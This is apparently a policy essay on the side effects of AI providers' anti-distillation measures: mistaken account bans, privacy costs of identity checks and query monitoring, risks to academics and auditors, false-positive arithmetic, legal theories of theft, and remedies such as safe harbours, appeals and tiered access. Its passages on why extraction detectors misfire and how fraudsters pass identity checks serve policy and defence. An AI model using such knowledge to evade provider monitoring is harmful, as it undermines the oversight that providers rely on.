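Honest customers can fail an identity check, as someone whose only valid document is digital would fail Anthropic's. Others could pass but don't want to submit a selfie, because they can't change their face after a data breach the way they can change a password. If one customer in 1,000 is a distiller, a provider that checks everyone collects documents from 999 innocent people for each distiller, and the distiller may have paid someone else to take the check.

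Query monitoring affects privacy too, because the provider has to keep prompts to examine them. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps requests to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days for safety monitoring, though not for training. A law firm that promises its clients immediate deletion may have to choose another model. Metadata is also revealing, and the methods Anthropic used to identify individual DeepSeek researchers could presumably identify a lawful customer's staff.

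### Small companies locked out

On 17 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). In its notice, Anthropic cited an unspecified breach of its usage policy and offered an online form for appeals. Staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, following a public complaint by Belo's chief executive, and the suspension was apparently a false positive.

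In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar ban that month. The employee wrote that about 70 colleagues lost access at once, and each received an email that seemed to concern only that person. The company was still waiting for a reply to its appeal more than a day later.

OpenAI customers also lost access to their accounts in a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026, according to a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's customer forum. OpenAI reported that it had resolved the problem, but customers whose accounts were still closed needed an individual review. In another thread, *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a customer describes losing systems built for their own business and for clients.

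These bans may have had nothing to do with distillation, but they show how much a mistaken ban can hurt a small company. Small companies are less likely than large ones to have a second provider ready or a contact who can get the account reopened.

Small firms also face extra checks when they sign up. In February Anthropic tightened verification for start-ups, educational accounts and security research programmes, because fraudsters had used these routes most often. On some models, Anthropic's restrictions on editing conversations apply only to new accounts, so a new company must adapt its software when an established competitor need not.

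### Academics and the ban on competing models

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The terms bind everyone who accepts them, so the ban covers a doctoral student with a Claude account as well as a company. Someone who downloads a collection of Claude's answers from a public website may not have agreed to any terms, even if the customer who posted the answers broke Anthropic's.

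The provider can close an account or sue, but as Toner noted, companies generally tolerate academic distillation that doesn't threaten their business. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

A researcher can't rely on that tolerance. It is often unclear whether a model "competes", because a university that publishes a small medical model for other scientists also makes it available to companies. An academic who uses a real name and describes the method in a paper is also easier to punish than a laboratory that hides its identity by using a reseller.

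Strict enforcement would also hinder research on distillation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had to train small models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 to find out how little imitation could transfer. Governments need more such experiments to judge how much Chinese developers gain from Claude. Researchers can use an open-weight model as the teacher instead, as Savani and colleagues did in testing their defence on a DeepSeek model. That avoids American providers' terms, but it makes American researchers more dependent on Chinese models, and they can't learn from it what a copier would gain from Claude.

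### Auditors who resemble distillers

Outside researchers test models for bias, errors and dangerous abilities, and their traffic can look much like an attempt to copy the model. An auditor checking whether a model treats job applicants differently based on their names may send the same template thousands of times, changing only the name. An auditor studying the model's reasoning has to ask for it. A team may also use several accounts because it has several members or wants to check whether the provider treats customers alike. Anthropic looks for high volume, repeated templates and requests for reasoning as signs of distillation.

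Wu and colleagues' audit of relays, for example, asked every question five times. To a provider, repeated attempts at difficult questions could look the same as someone collecting correct answers to copy the model.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a detector raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks when small groups of accounts ran a standard maths test, about as often as it did for distillation. The detector was responding to coordination between accounts, which evaluation teams and distillers both use.

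The risk of losing an account can discourage research before it starts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes the legal uncertainty and technical barriers that its authors, who are AI, security and legal researchers, faced in their own work. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and providers' terms often prohibit the outputs that such tests are meant to produce.

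### A low error rate and many false alarms

How many of a detector's flags are mistaken depends on how rare distillers are. If it catches a share *s* of distillers and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the innocent outnumber the guilty among flagged accounts whenever distillers' share of all accounts, *π*, satisfies

π < f / (s + f)

A detector that catches 90% of distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful accounts will flag more lawful accounts than distillers' accounts once distillers hold fewer than about one account in 900. The table starts from the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February. The other inputs are assumptions.

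| All accounts | Distillers' accounts | Distillers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 24,000 | 21,600 | 5,000 | 19% |
| 50 million | 24,000 | 21,600 | 50,000 | 70% |
| 5 million | 2,400 | 2,160 | 5,000 | 70% |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone, so a total in the tens of millions is plausible. The last row shows that if enforcement succeeds and nine in ten distillers leave, most of the accounts the detector flags will be false positives, whereas most were distillers before.

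An error rate of 0.1% is also lower than published methods tend to achieve. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compared seven detectors on batches of 1,500 queries. The best wrongly flagged 0.3% of innocent batches, and the other six wrongly flagged between about 7% and 17%.

Anthropic says it has done better with the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The classifier blocks requests, so the figure presumably counts requests rather than accounts. A blocked request does much less harm than a closed account, but heavy users make many requests. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* requests is

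1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, a company whose coding agents send 1,000 requests a day has a 63% chance of a false alarm every day. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of traps for model copiers, also warns that error rates per query may understate the risk to heavy lawful users. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. They probably cluster on customers with unusual prompts, so most companies would see fewer than this calculation suggests and an auditor would see more.

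Providers may not know their true error rate because they seldom learn for certain who was distilling. Lee (2026) notes in *Inference-Layer Security* that a genuine researcher can resemble a distiller. In Lee's simulation, where the right answers were known, a detector of several kinds of abuse scored 0.993 against those answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. A team relying on those labels would have greatly underestimated the detector. A provider with equally poor labels could also overestimate its detector.

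### Why distillation may not be theft

Sokhansanj's commentary, published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that distillation differs legally from stealing a model. A thief who breaks into Anthropic's systems gets the weights, while a distiller gets answers of the kind that Anthropic sells. Sokhansanj considers which of the company's rights that could infringe:

- **Copyright** might protect a model's software, but distillation does not copy it. Text that a model writes without enough human authorship has no copyright.
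- **Patents** protect particular inventions, and training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method.
- **Trade secrets** are hard to claim in answers that any customer can obtain.

The trade secret argument is strongest when somebody uses thousands of false accounts to learn more than a customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. But Sokhansanj thinks that case differs from distillation because it involved a private database and alleged copying of software code.

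Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they had. In September, OpenAI described an operation that extracted protected reasoning. That account makes a trade secret claim over the reasoning more plausible, but doesn't strengthen a claim over ordinary answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, could apply to some distillers. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms alone generally doesn't violate the Act, but using false credentials to regain access after the provider closes an account might. In another case, a court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to extract protected records from a public state website.

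Sokhansanj therefore wants policy to target fraudulent access rather than training on outputs. New rights over outputs would let AI companies restrict what others do with text the companies did not write, although they have benefited from open-source software and published research. Under this approach, the government would handle MiniMax's alleged use of false accounts, while a professor who trained a model on outputs obtained through an honest account would at most have a contract dispute with the provider. Sokhansanj would consider stronger measures if government testers found that distillation spreads dangerous abilities or strips out safeguards.

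Under the broader Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a German doctoral student who broke Anthropic's term against training could count as an attacker even if they had opened their account honestly.

In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* (Center for Data Innovation), Maldonado supports action but warns that careless drafting could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. It could also stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue. The bill creates no crime, and benchmarking should fall outside its definition if nobody uses the results to improve a model. But officials could infer a person's purpose from the volume and pattern of their queries, and auditors and distillers look most alike in both.

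### Access programmes, safe harbours, appeals and tiers

Some AI companies run programmes that approve researchers for access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* calls these programmes inadequate because they are underfunded, reach a limited range of people and depend on the companies being studied. A post with the same title adds that researchers must either wait for approval from unresponsive programmes or risk losing their accounts.

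The paper therefore asks companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The proposal covers research that looks for flaws, so it would help an auditor more than an academic who wants to train a student model.

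A distiller could also pose as a researcher. Anthropic found that fraudsters exploited educational and security research accounts more than most others, so automatically exempting these accounts would be risky. A provider could instead register a project and its expected volume in advance, and promise to contact the researchers before closing their accounts. But the provider would still choose which researchers to register, so their independence from it would remain a problem.

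Appeals are the best-documented remedy. Banned Claude users can log in to appeal and, in most cases, to export their data. A member of a suspended organisation can request a review. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in that period, about eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months.

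About 11% of appeals succeeded, reversing less than 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were mistaken, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal and innocent customers may switch providers instead of appealing. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people Anthropic mistook for distillers.

Tiered access would require identity checks only for heavy use or sensitive functions, so most customers would avoid them. OpenAI already does this for certain products and models. Tiers based on volume would miss campaigns like those of February, in which accounts averaged perhaps 22 exchanges a day at most. Tiers based on function are more promising, because a provider could let anyone ask ordinary questions and require identification only for access to the model's full reasoning, which auditors also want. Researchers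 would give up some privacy in return for better access.

### The case for accepting these costs

Most wrongly suspended customers can recover. Belo, for example, was offline for 15 hours. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Anthropic argues that developers release distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, and says that Z.AI distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. Maldonado adds that copied abilities could reach the Chinese military.

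Anthropic also bears some of the cost. By 许's account, it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic says that AI companies have an incentive to do nothing because distillers are paying customers. Giving up this revenue is some evidence that it takes the threat seriously. But Anthropic also gains if its rivals can't copy Claude, so the lost revenue doesn't show that the public benefits.

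The average cost to an honest customer is small. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. On average, an honest customer would pay for no more than one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 for each of these safeguards.

Human review could prevent most mistaken bans. In the example with 50 million accounts, the detector flags about 71,600. Nine people spending 15 minutes on each flagged account could review them all in about a year. If they wrongly confirmed one innocent account in 100, about 500 innocent customers would lose their accounts instead of 50,000. A large provider could afford nine reviewers, but it would need more than 300 if the detector produced 50,000 new false alarms every week.

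Review also takes time, but closing accounts quickly makes copying expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack. A provider could compromise by immediately withholding hidden reasoning from a suspicious account while leaving ordinary answers available until someone reviews the case.

Review and appeals would not help the people whom Anthropic excludes on purpose. Their payments help keep relays in business, and their prompts help hide the laboratories' prompts. Anthropic might shrink the relay market by selling limited access directly to identified students and programmers in China. But it would have to trust identity checks that account sellers already know how to pass, and it would need Beijing's approval to offer the service.
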